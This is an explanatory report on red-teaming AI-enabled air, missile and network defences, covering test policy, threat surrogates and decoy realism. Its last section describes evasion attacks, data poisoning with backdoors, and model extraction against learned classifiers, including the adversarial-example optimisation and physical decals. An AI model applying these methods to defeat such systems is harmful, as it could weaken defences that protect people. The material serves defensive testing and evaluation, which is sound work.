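# Red-teaming AI-enabled defensive systems against capable adversaries

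## AI-enabled defences, red teams and capable adversaries

Armed forces and computer network operators use machine learning to help detect, track, classify and stop attacks. The main military case is air and missile defence, which uses radars, cameras, command software, jammers, guns and interceptor missiles to protect a place or a force against drones, aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. The other large case is network defence, where software monitors traffic for intruders. A defence is AI-enabled when a learned component performs at least one of its functions, such as classifying a target or recommending that an operator fire. Red-teaming means having people or software play the enemy and look for weak points in the defence, ideally before a real enemy finds them.

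A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour developers fit to data rather than write as explicit rules. Most military automation is older and follows explicit rules. The fullest public treatment of how this difference affects testing is the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The department treats expert systems, search routines and other programs that follow human-written rules as "just software", to which ordinary software testing applies, and considers machine learning new. A trained model gets its procedure from examples, may contain hundreds of millions of numerical parameters with no plain meaning, and can change its output sharply when its input changes slightly.

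Whether a system is AI-enabled is separate from whether it is autonomous. A gun that opens fire without a human order may follow only fixed rules, while a system whose trained classifier only advises an operator is AI-enabled but not autonomous. Most military models also do not keep learning in the field. According to the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), part of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), engineers usually train and test a model before deploying it. The same input then gives the same output, and variation comes from noisy sensors and changing surroundings. An attacker who finds a weakness in such a model can therefore expect it to remain until the next update.

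### One drone and one ballistic missile

Air defenders divide their work into an engagement chain of six steps: detect, track, classify, assign a weapon, engage, and assess the result. The steps are the same for a small drone and a ballistic missile, but the two threats make different steps difficult.

Detection begins with a radar that sends out pulses and flags any echo stronger than the background, using a threshold rule that long predates machine learning. A small drone flies low and slowly and returns an echo much like a bird's, so defenders add cameras, microphones and radio receivers, some of which use machine learning. TTP's *Low-cost handheld detection of non-cooperative UAS with edge machine learning* (2025) describes a pocket-sized receiver with a model trained on drones' radio emissions. The device is a proof of concept, and the claim that it could detect unfamiliar types of drone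 comes from the company itself. Such a receiver could not detect a drone that sends no radio signal. A ballistic missile is easier to notice than a small drone but leaves defenders less time to respond. DOT&E, the office of the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, says one large US radar can acquire and track a missile "threat complex", the warhead together with the objects that fly alongside it, and pass the data to the command network.

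To track an object, software joins successive detections into one path and predicts where the object will go next. Once a ballistic missile's engine has burned out, gravity and air resistance determine most of its course, and handwritten equations predict it well. A drone is harder to predict because it can turn, climb or hover. A trained model may help to link its detections across several sensors or predict its next manoeuvre, though older statistical filters do this too. Missiles that manoeuvre at hypersonic speed are also much harder to predict. DOT&E lists a simulated engagement of one by the Navy's Aegis system, not an actual interception.

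Learned components are easiest to find in the classification step. *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (Military Times, 2026) describes a test at a disused Dutch airbase in which software from the company Intelic combined data from several radars, sensors and cameras to identify an incoming object as an attack. A reconnaissance drone then used image recognition to confirm that the object was an enemy drone. The corresponding problem in missile defence is to tell the warhead from spent rocket parts and decoys. A system can compare each object's size, motion and heat with stored descriptions, or use a classifier trained on examples. Public documents rarely reveal which method a fielded radar uses.

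The defence then assigns a weapon to each threat. A conventional program ranks the threats by time to impact and picks the available weapon most likely to stop each one. Developers can also train a model to do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries sequences of choices and receives a score at the end. The Department of Defense counts automated defensive weapon systems among the uses of this technique. The system may choose between a jammer, a gun, a cheap interceptor drone and a costly missile to stop a drone, while for a ballistic missile it more often has to decide which battery should fire and how many interceptors to use.

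The engagement may include a human decision, an automated one, or both. In the Dutch test, a person gave the order to launch, and the interceptor drone then used onboard AI to reach its target. Intelic's chief executive told Military Times that the whole process could run without a person. He also said that a commander facing a jet-propelled drone sometimes has only a few seconds to decide. Interceptor missiles have long steered by guidance laws, which are formulas that calculate a collision course from the target's measured motion.

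Last, the defence assesses the result. A camera may show the drone falling, or a radar may show one track breaking into fragments. If the system wrongly records a kill, the attacking weapon gets through as a "leaker". If it wrongly records a miss, it fires a second interceptor at wreckage. A learned component can also help with this judgement, but people outside the programme usually cannot tell whether one does.

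Network defence follows a comparable sequence. Software detects unusual activity, links related events, assesses whether they are hostile, isolates a machine or blocks an account, and checks whether the intruder has gone. Rule-based systems rely on lists of known malicious programs, while learned systems use anomaly detection, in which a model learns the patterns of ordinary traffic and flags departures from them.

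### What a red team is

A red team consists of people or software that play the adversary and try to make the system under test fail. That system is everything the test evaluates: sensors, software, weapons, networks and operators. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the use of red to a Prussian table-top war game of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union in its simulations for the US government, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to assess the security of classified systems.

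Four other activities are easily confused with red-teaming. The first, developmental testing, helps engineers find faults and check that a system meets its specifications. The second, operational testing, measures whether ordinary users can accomplish a mission with the system under realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the traditional order, in which a system must pass developmental testing before it moves on to operational testing, and failing either sends it back to the designers. The National Academies committee doubts that this clear division suits AI, because developers retrain and replace models so often.

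A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once, usually under conditions chosen by its sponsor. The Dutch airbase flight, for example, is good evidence that radar detection, image recognition and an interceptor drone can work from one control panel, but it gives little evidence of how they would perform against an opponent who has studied all three. A safety review assesses whether the system might injure its operators, strike people it should not or escape control, which are risks even with no enemy present.

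These activities overlap in practice. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a review before development and another before fielding, and reviewers must look at test plans that include possible adversary action. A red team can also work within a developmental or operational test. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) outlines a division of labour in which red teams find ways to attack the system and testers then try those attacks on it repeatedly. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but repeated trials are needed to measure how often the attack works.

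Red-teaming has a narrower meaning in AI evaluation, where it commonly means that people interact with a language model, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation, to draw out incorrect or harmful behaviour. Majumdar and colleagues object that this work concentrates on the model and neglects the system around it. Military red teams more often oppose a plan, a unit or a complete weapon system, and they may also target people and procedures. This difference matters in air defence. A red team that makes an image classifier mistake a drone for a bird has found a fault in the model, but whether the drone then reaches its target also depends on the radar track, the other sensors and the operator. Majumdar and colleagues also want red teams to question, at the start of a project, whether AI is needed at all, but weapons testers mostly receive a system that somebody has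 already decided to build.

### Why an average is not enough

The Pentagon's guidebook gives a technical argument for red-teaming learned components. Testers of an aircraft or a gun usually measure performance under a range of conditions and interpolate between them. This works because physical performance mostly changes smoothly, and because engineers know where it does not, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense notes that for most machine-learning models, no theory predicts where performance will change abruptly. A model may therefore fail between tested points, under conditions that look safe, and testers who use the usual methods tend to overestimate how predictable it is.

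A little notation makes the consequence plain. Let p(x) be the probability that a defence stops an attack under conditions x, where x includes the route, the weather, the type of weapon and any decoys. An ordinary test estimates an average,

average = Σ w(x) p(x),

where the weights w(x) reflect how often testers expect each set of conditions and add up to one. An adversary who knows the defence chooses the conditions. If A is the set of attacks that he can carry out, the figure that concerns the defender is the minimum of p(x) over A.

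Suppose a defence operates under 100 equally likely sets of conditions. It stops 95 per cent of attacks in 98 of them and 10 per cent in the other two, for an average of (98 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.10) / 100, or about 93 per cent. But it stops only 10 per cent of attacks by an opponent who has found the two weak sets of conditions and can bring them about.

The department therefore wants average and worst-case performance measured separately. For the worst case, it recommends sequential red-teaming, in which the result of each trial determines the next, and automated searches for inputs that make the model fail. The available search tools rely on an accredited simulation, one that an authority has officially approved for a stated use. A search in a poor simulation may return failures that could never happen in practice and miss real ones.

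Runtime assurance is a partial remedy. A monitor checks the learned component's output and, if it appears untrustworthy, hands control to a simpler, more dependable component. Testers must then also check that the monitor recognises bad cases, that the switch happens in time and that the simpler component can do the job. The guidebook also describes some worst-case errors as tolerable because they occur in conditions seldom met in operations. That reasoning is reasonable for accidents but much weaker against an enemy, who can make those conditions common.

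The guidebook is advice, and its existence does not show that any programme has followed it. In slides on the policy, CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, places instructions and manuals, which state what testers must do, above guidebooks, which explain how to do it. The binding rules for operational testing include the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which covers military systems generally, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous ones. The Department of Defense (2026) has since added a companion guidebook on autonomous systems. In *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, Jamison (2026) reported another manual, for cyber testing.

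### Capable adversaries and attacker access

A capable adversary has the knowledge, resources and time to find weaknesses, exploit them and adapt. Strong opponents differ from weak ones in what they know about the system, what they can spend, how freely they can choose when and how to attack, and how well they learn from failure. The grading below is rough because opponents within each group differ widely.

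| | Hobbyist | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Public material and what is visible from outside | Weeks of watching, bribed insiders, stolen passwords | Intelligence services, captured equipment, sometimes copies of the system |
| Resources | One or a few commercial drones, or free software tools | Money for equipment and hired specialists | Factories, laboratories, test ranges and large stocks of weapons |
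| Choice of time and method | Free to choose, but with few methods | Considerable; can move to an easier target | Can wait, combine methods and attack several places together |
| Learning from failure | A few attempts, often ended by a lost drone or an arrest | Repeats what pays and drops what does not | Records each attack, analyses it and changes the next |

Resources are the easiest of the four to observe. In written testimony to the US Congress, Lieutenant General Collins of the Missile Defense Agency counted more than 100 ballistic missiles, over 150 attack drones and 30 cruise missiles in Iran's 13 April 2024 raid on Israel. On 1 October 2024, Iran fired more than 200 ballistic missiles. The defender thus faced two very different raids from one opponent within six months, although these figures do not show why the attack changed or what Iran had learned in between.

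Attacker access is what a red team's members may know or touch, and it is how the team imitates an adversary's knowledge. At the lowest level, they only observe the system from outside. With more access, they may provoke it and watch how it responds, read its documents or training data, or, at the highest level, examine the complete model. A result means little unless the testers state the level of access. When a team with full access succeeds, it has found a weakness, but a real enemy might never find it. Success from outside is a much more serious warning. Failure from outside is not reassuring if the enemy is expected to have spies.

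How much access a red team should have to the model is disputed. The National Academies committee found that much published research assumes unimpeded access, and judged such attacks unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with normal protections. It wanted testers to separate academic attacks from those a near-peer power could carry out. But it also acknowledged that an attack developed on an accessible model sometimes works on another, and that an enemy could benefit from having the training data alone. Whether full access is a sensible assumption also depends on where the model is kept. An enemy may recover an interceptor drone that carries its recognition software on board, but probably won't capture a model in a guarded command post.

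Some attacks don't require breaking into a computer. The committee proposed separate research on adversaries who rely on camouflage, concealment and denial, and on those who first breach the network and then attack the model. It expected ordinary cyber weaknesses to remain the main route of attack. A red team that tests only the learned component could therefore miss the most likely attacks.

Hitting the protected target is only one thing an adversary may want. Others are:

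- Empty magazines. Cheap drones can draw expensive interceptors, and a later attack then meets a defence with nothing left to fire.
- A shot at a friendly or civilian aircraft. This costs lives and aircraft, and may make commanders impose limits that help the next attack.
- A defence that its own operators switch off. Repeated false alarms or puzzling advice can destroy their trust without damaging any equipment.
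- Information. A probing attack may reveal where the sensors are, how quickly the defence reacts and what it ignores.
- Delay. When a commander has only seconds, uncertainty about one object may be enough.

Users can lose trust in a defensive system because of how it was designed. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a chemical-agent detector whose developers are rewarded for catching every attack. They train it with such a heavy penalty for missed attacks that false alarms multiply, perhaps until the detector is useless on a real mission. An enemy who can trigger those alarms at will can defeat the detector without evading it. A red team that counts only the attacks that get through can therefore report a success for the defence when the adversary has achieved his aim. The score should also include interceptors used, friendly aircraft engaged and minutes the defence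 was out of action.

### Who does the testing

Several US bodies share responsibility for testing. DOT&E advises the defence secretary on operational and live-fire testing and, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), reports each year under a federal statute. The office for Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments issued the AI guidebook. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has written frameworks for testing models, how they are integrated into systems, how people use them and how they perform on missions. The Missile Defense Agency develops the national missile defences and takes part in their flight tests. According to Roll Call's *US military finishes layered missile defense system test* (2015), the Ballistic Missile Defense System Operational Test Agency attended one of these tests, which took place near Wake Island in 2015 and cost about $230 million.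 The Army Test and Evaluation Command assesses Army equipment, including prototypes of a new air-defence radar in 2024. The Air Force Test Center runs developmental tests of aircraft, munitions and command systems.

Other countries and alliances have counterparts, though their duties do not match exactly. IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting* reports that NATO's Allied Command Transformation brought together more than 30 countries and over 100 companies in Latvia to test AI-assisted targeting and counter-drone systems. NATO calls this experimentation, not procurement. In Britain, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) worked with the Army Trials Unit and the Joint Effects Trials and Development Group on Project VANAHEIM, which placed counter-drone equipment with light infantry. Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* mentions 13 suppliers and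 tests in Germany and Poland in the summer of 2025. The Israel Missile Defense Organization, part of the defence ministry, tests Israel's interceptors, often with the US Missile Defense Agency. In Ukraine, a state institute that tests and certifies weapons conducts official trials, while Brave1, a government technology cluster, helps developers try their products with military users.

Most of the public evidence is American. DOT&E keeps its annual reports from 2000 to 2025 on its website, and the Pentagon has cleared its main AI testing rules for public release. The public record therefore contains more faults in American systems than in others, but this reflects disclosure more than quality. The American record also has large gaps. For example, the Army finished its assessment of the new radar in December 2024, and DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* gives the dates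 and next steps, but the report on how well the radar performed is classified.

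## Representing the enemy's weapons and tactics in a test

Testers seldom have an enemy's own missiles because, as DOT&E notes, foreign weapons are hard to acquire. Most tests therefore rely on threat surrogates, which are targets, emitters or models that stand in for the real weapon. A surrogate may be a rocket with a mock warhead, a small jet drone that flies like a cruise missile, a jammer on a truck or a stream of simulated radar echoes. For tests of space systems, DOT&E's *Threat Representation* gives an order of preference that would also suit air defence: the actual threat, then an accredited surrogate, then an accredited simulation. The last resort is a "white card", where a referee tells the operators that an attack has happened.

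No surrogate matches the real weapon exactly, so testers must decide which differences matter. This is harder when the defence contains a learned component, because its developers may not know which features of a target it relies on.

### What makes a surrogate representative

The Missile Defense Agency's *Targets and Countermeasures* says live targets must accurately represent "key characteristics" of real threats. Which characteristics are key depends on the defence. DOT&E's *Test Limitations*, a worked example for people who write test plans, uses an invented ship-launched interceptor called Sea Shark. The available target drones differ from enemy anti-ship missiles in speed, altitude profile, manoeuvrability, radar echo, size and shape, heat, countermeasures and radar emissions. The planners in the example consider speed and altitude the most important differences. Sea Shark may have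 an easier task in the test than in war, which puts the relevance of the result in doubt. The planners propose simulating the missing flight profiles and developing a better target.

The main features of an attack bear on different parts of the defence:

| Feature | What it tests | What a test with a poor surrogate may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flight path | How early sensors see the weapon and how well software predicts its course | A tracker that loses weapons when they dive or turn hard |
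| Signature (radar echo, heat, sound, radio emissions) | Detection and classification | A classifier that does not recognise the real weapon |
| Electronic attack | Sensors and data links under jamming or deception | A radar that works well only in quiet conditions |
| Decoys | The choice of which object to shoot at | A method that rejects only easy decoys |
| Numbers | Tracking capacity and interceptor stocks | A defence that runs out of either |
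| Timing | The speed of decisions and reloading | Operators or software that fall behind |

Electronic attack is a condition of the whole test as well as a property of the target, because the jammer may be on the attacking weapon, on an aircraft far behind it or on the ground. The test jammer's power has to match the real one's. A radar's echo from a target weakens with the fourth power of distance because the signal travels out and back, while the signal from a jammer on the target travels one way and weakens with the square. The echo therefore stands out from the jamming only when the target is close. If jamming is the radar's main limit, detection distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the jammer's power. A surrogate jammer with a tenth of the real one's power would let the radar detect the target about three times as far away as it could in war.

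Unlike noise jamming, deceptive jamming sends false echoes that make the defence track objects that do not exist. A surrogate that replays one recorded signal cannot represent a jammer that changes its behaviour in response to the radar. DOT&E reports that the Pentagon's threat-data unit for testers has begun to develop AI-driven models of such threats to test electronic warfare systems that also use AI.

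Testers also need a surrogate for the enemy's tactics. For space tests, DOT&E prefers an opposing-force commander who plans coordinated attacks and launches them in a realistic sequence. Its guidance also forbids testers to omit a threat merely because the system wasn't designed to withstand it. Flying missile targets one at a time, on a schedule the operators know, would meet neither standard, even if each target accurately represented an enemy missile.

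### How a mismatch misleads a classifier

A subscale drone is a convenient substitute for an enemy aircraft because it is smaller and cheaper, and engineers can fit it with a reflector that makes its radar echo as strong as a full-sized aircraft's. It is therefore suitable for testing how far away a radar can detect the aircraft. However, the reflector does not reproduce the finer pattern of the aircraft's echo, which includes reflections from separate parts of the airframe and flicker from the engine blades. This doesn't affect a handwritten rule based on speed, height and echo strength, but a trained classifier may depend on the finer pattern because training reinforces the use of any feature that separates the examples.

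The effect of using a surrogate depends on whether it is used in training, testing or both. Suppose developers train a classifier on recordings of a drone that stands in for an enemy aircraft, and the classifier learns to recognise the flicker of the drone's engine. It might recognise 98 per cent of new flights by the same drone but only 60 per cent of flights by the enemy aircraft. If the testers also use the drone, they will report 98 per cent, and more flights with it will not reveal the error.

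A surrogate can also make a system look worse than it is. Any classifier trained on genuine recordings of the enemy aircraft might reject a drone standing in for it as unfamiliar, and the testers would then report a failure that would not occur in war. Developers and testers can reduce the risk by using different surrogates from each other. A much lower score on the testers' surrogate than on the developers' is a warning, although it does not show which score is closer to the truth.

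Decoys pose the same problem. *Shielded from Oversight* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016) reports that the target in a US interception test in October 2002 apparently flew with one large balloon and two small ones. The classifier in that test may not have been a learned one, but a model trained on many such scenes could learn to pick the object of a particular size or brightness without needing to learn anything about warheads. An enemy could remove the difference the model relies on by making decoys that resemble the warhead, or a warhead that resembles the decoys.

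The US armed services must compare each surrogate with the real threat before an operational test, and DOT&E approves its use through the test plan. Under the U.S. Navy instruction *Validation of Navy Threat Simulators, Targets and Digital Threat Models and Simulations* (2017), someone independent of the surrogate's developer leads the comparison. The report must list how the surrogate differs from approved intelligence on the threat and explain how those differences could affect a test. New intelligence may require a new report. The instruction was due to lapse after five years unless the Navy renewed it.

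This process is limited by the quality of the intelligence behind it. In fiscal year 2020, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that intelligence agencies had too little insight into the Missile Defense Agency's threat models to validate them, so flaws or bias in the models could go undetected. A learned classifier adds a further difficulty because a report may list every difference in speed, size and echo strength but omit the one feature the classifier uses.

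### Threats that change faster than targets

The most detailed recent evidence on threat realism is DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, an assessment for fiscal year 2025 of the US network of interceptors, radars, satellites and command software. DOT&E assesses the system as a whole and does not say which of its functions, if any, are learned. But Collins told Congress in April 2026 that the Missile Defense Agency is embedding machine learning across its sensors and weapons, partly to allocate weapons against large raids that come in several waves. If developers train or test such a component against the existing targets, the gaps in how those targets represent real threats will also limit that training or testing.

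DOT&E's list of challenges begins with the need for realistic and emerging threats in flight and ground tests. Since fiscal year 2021, DOT&E has warned that adversaries develop weapons faster than the agency develops targets and threat models. In the previous year's edition, also titled *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, it acknowledged that the agency had improved how it models threats but added that a model can still take several years to develop. The enemy may change the weapon during that time.

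DOT&E also criticises the agency for designing many flight tests to demonstrate one new capability rather than to reproduce a battle. DOT&E's table for fiscal year 2025 lists 22 events, but defenders fired real interceptors at targets in only three. In December 2024 a new system on Guam intercepted one medium-range ballistic missile. In May 2025 two Aegis destroyers engaged ballistic targets in a NATO exercise. In June a Patriot battery shot down a manoeuvring surrogate for an aircraft or cruise missile that carried electronic-attack equipment. Most of the other events were tracking exercises, laboratory tests, simulations, cyber tests or flights to collect data.

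The June test is useful evidence that Patriot can work against some jamming. DOT&E reports another such test in August 2023, when the Army intercepted a subscale aircraft that was using electronic attack. But each test involved a single target, and DOT&E's wider finding for 2025 is that flight tests, ground tests and detailed simulations have all included too little variety in countermeasures, electronic attack and raid size. They have also included too few realistic scenes of debris after an interception and too few engagements involving several parts of the network.

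Raid size is the easiest of these gaps to see from outside. In an October 2023 test, a US ship simultaneously engaged two short-range ballistic missiles and two drones standing in for cruise missiles. DOT&E called this the largest integrated air and missile defence test in the Indo-Pacific up to then. Iran's April 2024 raid on Israel was about 70 times as large by Collins's count. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because several countries shared the defence and no single ship faced the whole raid. Even so, a test with four targets cannot show how software sets priorities among hundreds of tracks or what happens when interceptors run short. The agency needs simulations for such cases, and those require accredited models of the threat.

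### A "small number" with "simple countermeasures"

DOT&E says the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the long-range interceptors that protect US territory, has demonstrated a capability against "a small number" of ballistic missiles with ranges above 3,000 kilometres and "simple countermeasures". This assessment applies only when the full sensor network supports the system.

DOT&E gives no public figure for the number of missiles. It credits the defence with capability against "representative raids" of short-range missiles in regional wars, but does not use that phrase for the homeland. It also does not define a simple countermeasure. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* uses the general term broadly, to include payloads that confuse sensors, changes to the warhead, manoeuvring or multiple warheads, and attacks on the defence's equipment. Elsewhere in its assessment,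 DOT&E lists electronic attack separately from countermeasures, so the credited capability probably does not include heavy jamming.

DOT&E also makes no claim about how the network would perform after losing a radar, which an enemy might well attack first. Its finding of demonstrated capability covers only ballistic missiles, not cruise missiles or hypersonic gliders aimed at the United States, and DOT&E gives no probability of success.

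This does not show that the defence would fail against a harder attack. DOT&E planned a classified assessment for February 2026, which may contain evidence unavailable to the public. But its public judgement has stayed almost word for word the same for three years. During that time the agency successfully tested an interceptor with a selectable two- or three-stage booster, which enlarged the space in which the system can engage a missile. This is a real gain, but it gives DOT&E no reason to conclude that the system could defeat more missiles or better decoys.

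Outside critics describe nearly the same limit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Golden Dome*, cites an American Physical Society study in which physicists judged that within 15 years the system could not be expected to cope reliably with more than the simplest attacks by a few relatively unsophisticated missiles. The study forecasts performance, whereas DOT&E summarises test results, so they agree mainly on how far the good evidence extends.

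### The targets and emitters that testers lack

Some of the missing realism is a matter of equipment. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from the same annual report, lists what the ranges need:

- Aircraft. Testers lack enough aircraft that can imitate modern enemy fighters, with electronically steered radars tied to digital jammers. They also need full-sized targets for fighters, bombers and helicopters. The Army no longer has fighters of its own with which to test how its air defences track and identify aircraft under jamming, and must borrow them from the other services.
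- Cruise missiles. The Navy's supersonic target, the GQM-163, needs to fly farther, dive more steeply and make evasive manoeuvres. Both it and the slower BQM-177 need better electronic-attack equipment, some of which the Navy is now adding. The Navy also wants a target that cruises below the speed of sound and then accelerates past it, as some anti-ship missiles do.
- Hypersonic weapons. The Missile Defense Agency flew its first hypersonic target in fiscal year 2025. Later ones must cover the full range of speeds, sideways turns and final manoeuvres.
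- Drone swarms. DOT&E asks for accredited surrogates for swarms of aerial drones and uncrewed boats in connection with tests of shipboard lasers. It also wants ranges to keep a continuously updated stock of surrogate drones and the space and radio frequencies to operate many at once.
- Jammers and other emitters. Ranges need more of them, and more kinds, to reproduce the crowded radio conditions of a modern war. For recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes, testers had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated.

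The list is a request for investment, and an office that wants better ranges has an interest in describing the gaps fully. But the same problems also appear in its assessments of individual programmes. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for 2023 lists the lack of a suitable surrogate and little or no testing under electronic attack among the common limitations. The drone entry deserves the most caution because it shows a shortage for one kind of naval weapon and does not establish how well the Army can imitate a swarm.

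When targets are scarce, developers have fewer kinds of examples to train learned components on, and testers have no unfamiliar targets left to test them with.

### Parametric targets

Incomplete intelligence limits how accurately engineers can copy an enemy missile, even with a generous budget. Analysts may know that a new missile carries decoys and a jammer without knowing how many decoys it has or how strong the jammer is. Engineers usually build a target to match the best estimate, which may be wrong. A parametric target has features that testers can set across a range of plausible values. DOT&E urges the Missile Defense Agency to keep investigating such targets so that testers can explore possible variations quickly and methodically. It recommends parametric threats for ground tests in particular, but does not describe a design.

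Factorial experiments, a statistical method in which testers change several features at once, fit this purpose. In *A Brief Introduction to Design of Experiments*, Telford explains that these designs estimate both the effect of each feature and the combined effect of several, and reports that analysts have used experimental design in ballistic missile defence studies.

A small invented example shows why combined effects matter. A defence stops 90 per cent of missiles that have neither a jammer nor decoys, 85 per cent of those with only a jammer and 85 per cent of those with only decoys. If the two effects simply added up, it would stop 80 per cent of missiles with both. When testers try the combination, it stops 40 per cent. The interaction is

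0.40 − 0.85 − 0.85 + 0.90 = −0.40,

or 40 percentage points worse than the separate tests suggest. This could happen if the radar needs a clear signal to tell decoys from the warhead and the jammer removes it.

Five features with two settings each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Twenty runs of each make 640, which is feasible in a laboratory or simulation but impractical with live missiles. Testers would therefore test the range of combinations on the ground and use a few flights to check selected ones. When better intelligence arrives, they can use the results nearest to the new estimate while they wait for an exact copy. They can also tell intelligence analysts which unknown feature makes the most difference. Developers of a classifier can train it on some combinations and keep others back for testing, so that it cannot succeed by memorising one target.

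Testing a feature at two settings is enough only if performance changes gradually between them. Testers cannot assume this of a learned component, so they also need to test intermediate values. They will still miss the effects of any feature that nobody thought to vary. The target is also harder to validate, because it represents a range of possible missiles and an intelligence agency has no single original to compare it with.

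### The limits of realism

Missile defence officials can fairly reply that nobody could stage a fully realistic attack. DOT&E says that range safety, security, cost and logistics constrain live testing, and that modern weapons need far more airspace than the ranges have. In September 2023 the Army fired a Patriot missile as a target for a unit with a new radar. DOT&E reported that safety limits and communication problems between sensor and interceptor prevented an interception. The Army succeeded in a similar test that December. In August 2023 a faulty target had spoiled a test of a different radar. Each extra target in a raid adds another chance of such a fault and more falling debris.

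Expensive tests are also easy to postpone. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, cites a 2020 GAO finding that over a decade the Missile Defense Agency carried out only 37 per cent of its yearly testing as originally planned. The causes included limited availability of ranges and targets.

Governments have good reasons to keep test details secret, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking official claims. A realistic decoy can reveal what a government knows about an enemy's weapon, and the decoy's performance in a test can reveal what the defence is able to distinguish. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that in May 2002 the Missile Defense Agency announced it would classify target details for all later tests of the homeland system. The group has continued to use public information to make its case, and in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests* (2019)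 it concluded that none of the system's 18 interception tests through 2018 had included realistic decoys.

The dispute continued in 2022, when the American Physical Society alleged that testers had deliberately made decoys easy to distinguish from the target. The American Institute of Physics reported that an agency spokesperson pointed to recent successes in "operationally realistic scenarios". Outsiders cannot tell which description is right without the target data. DOT&E can see more than the public or the physicists, so its complaint about limited countermeasures carries particular weight. It has also acknowledged the agency's efforts, writing in its 2024 assessment that the agency "strives for operational realism".

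Testing one new capability at a time helps engineers find the cause of a failure. If a new radar, a new interceptor and a new decoy all appear in the same flight and the interceptor misses, engineers may struggle to tell why. An older planning document, *European GMD Mission Test Concept*, describes a series of flights that each examined a different capability. It describes the series as too limited to give statistical confidence in the system's effectiveness, but sufficient for a minimal accreditation of the simulations used in ground tests.

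That justification works for a single flight but less well for a whole programme. Simulations can extend the evidence to larger raids only if somebody has checked them against realistic flights, which is the first reason DOT&E gives for wanting such flights. Its other two reasons are to see how parts of the network affect one another and to collect data on operations that span land, sea, air and space.

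Collins told Congress that the agency now plans to test at least once a quarter and to combine flight, ground and cyber tests. More frequent tests would let the agency try new software sooner and make each failure less of a setback. They would address DOT&E's criticism only if some of the additional flights include stronger jamming, better decoys and larger raids.

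## Attacks on the learned components

A classifier can fail because nobody trained it on the right kind of target, or because an enemy has worked out which input will confuse it. The three main forms of attack are evasion, data poisoning and model extraction.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input without altering the model itself. They might put a printed pattern on a vehicle or transmit a radio signal alongside a drone's own to make the model miss or mislabel the object. Ordinary decoys and jamming also mislead a defence, but they don't rely on errors specific to trained models.

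In data poisoning, the attacker changes the examples the model learns from. He can do this by breaking into a database or by influencing the scenes that the defender's sensors record. The second method matters if developers retrain a model on data from the front. One variant of poisoning is the backdoor, in which the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. The National Academies committee considered it intractable to test a model against every possible trigger. It suggested that testers plant a simulated backdoor and check whether a separate monitor detects the failure.

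In model extraction, the attacker submits many inputs and uses the responses to copy the model or learn about its training data. An enemy can rarely see an air defence system's outputs directly, but can still see whether a radar follows its drone and whether an interceptor launches.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Step of the engagement chain |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Control of what a sensor receives during the attack; knowledge of the model, or of a similar one, helps greatly | Mainly detection and classification, with tracking and later steps suffering as a result |
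| Data poisoning | Influence over the training data, through a break-in, a supplier or the recorded scenes | Any step that uses the poisoned model |
| Model extraction | Repeated inputs and some view of the responses | None directly; a copied model helps to prepare an evasion attack |

These attacks can enter a system at many points. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) marks eight entry points on a diagram that runs from the surroundings and sensors through the stored data and the training process to the model in use. Bastian manages SABER, a red-teaming programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. He complains that most academic work has ignored both the system around the model and attacks that someone could carry out physically.

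### From an altered image to an altered object

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. In the standard formulation, the attacker looks for the alteration δ that

maximises L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the original image or signal, y is the correct answer and f(x + δ) is the model's output for the altered input. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer, and ε limits the size of the alteration δ. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to lower the loss, whereas the attacker alters the input to raise it. With full access to the model, he can calculate which changes raise the loss fastest. Without that access, he has to estimate them from the model's responses, or prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

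The formula assumes that the attacker can edit the input after the sensor has recorded it. An enemy outside the network has to alter the object itself, and he gets one alteration for the whole approach. His problem becomes to find the δ that

maximises the average of L(f(t(x, δ)), y) over t, with δ in P.

Each t is one set of viewing conditions, and P is the set of patterns that the attacker can actually make and attach. Averaging over viewing conditions can mislead the attacker, as it misleads testers, because a pattern that does well on average may still fail at the moment when the defence decides to fire.

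A decal loses detail with distance. If it is two metres wide, it is about 36 pixels wide in an image where each pixel spans 5.6 centimetres of ground, and only 18 pixels wide from twice as far away. Viewed at 60 degrees from straight on, its pattern appears half as long. Haze and low sun change the pattern's colours and contrast. A different sensor may not pick up the pattern at all, because inks that differ strongly in visible light can look much the same in a thermal image and have little effect on a radar echo.

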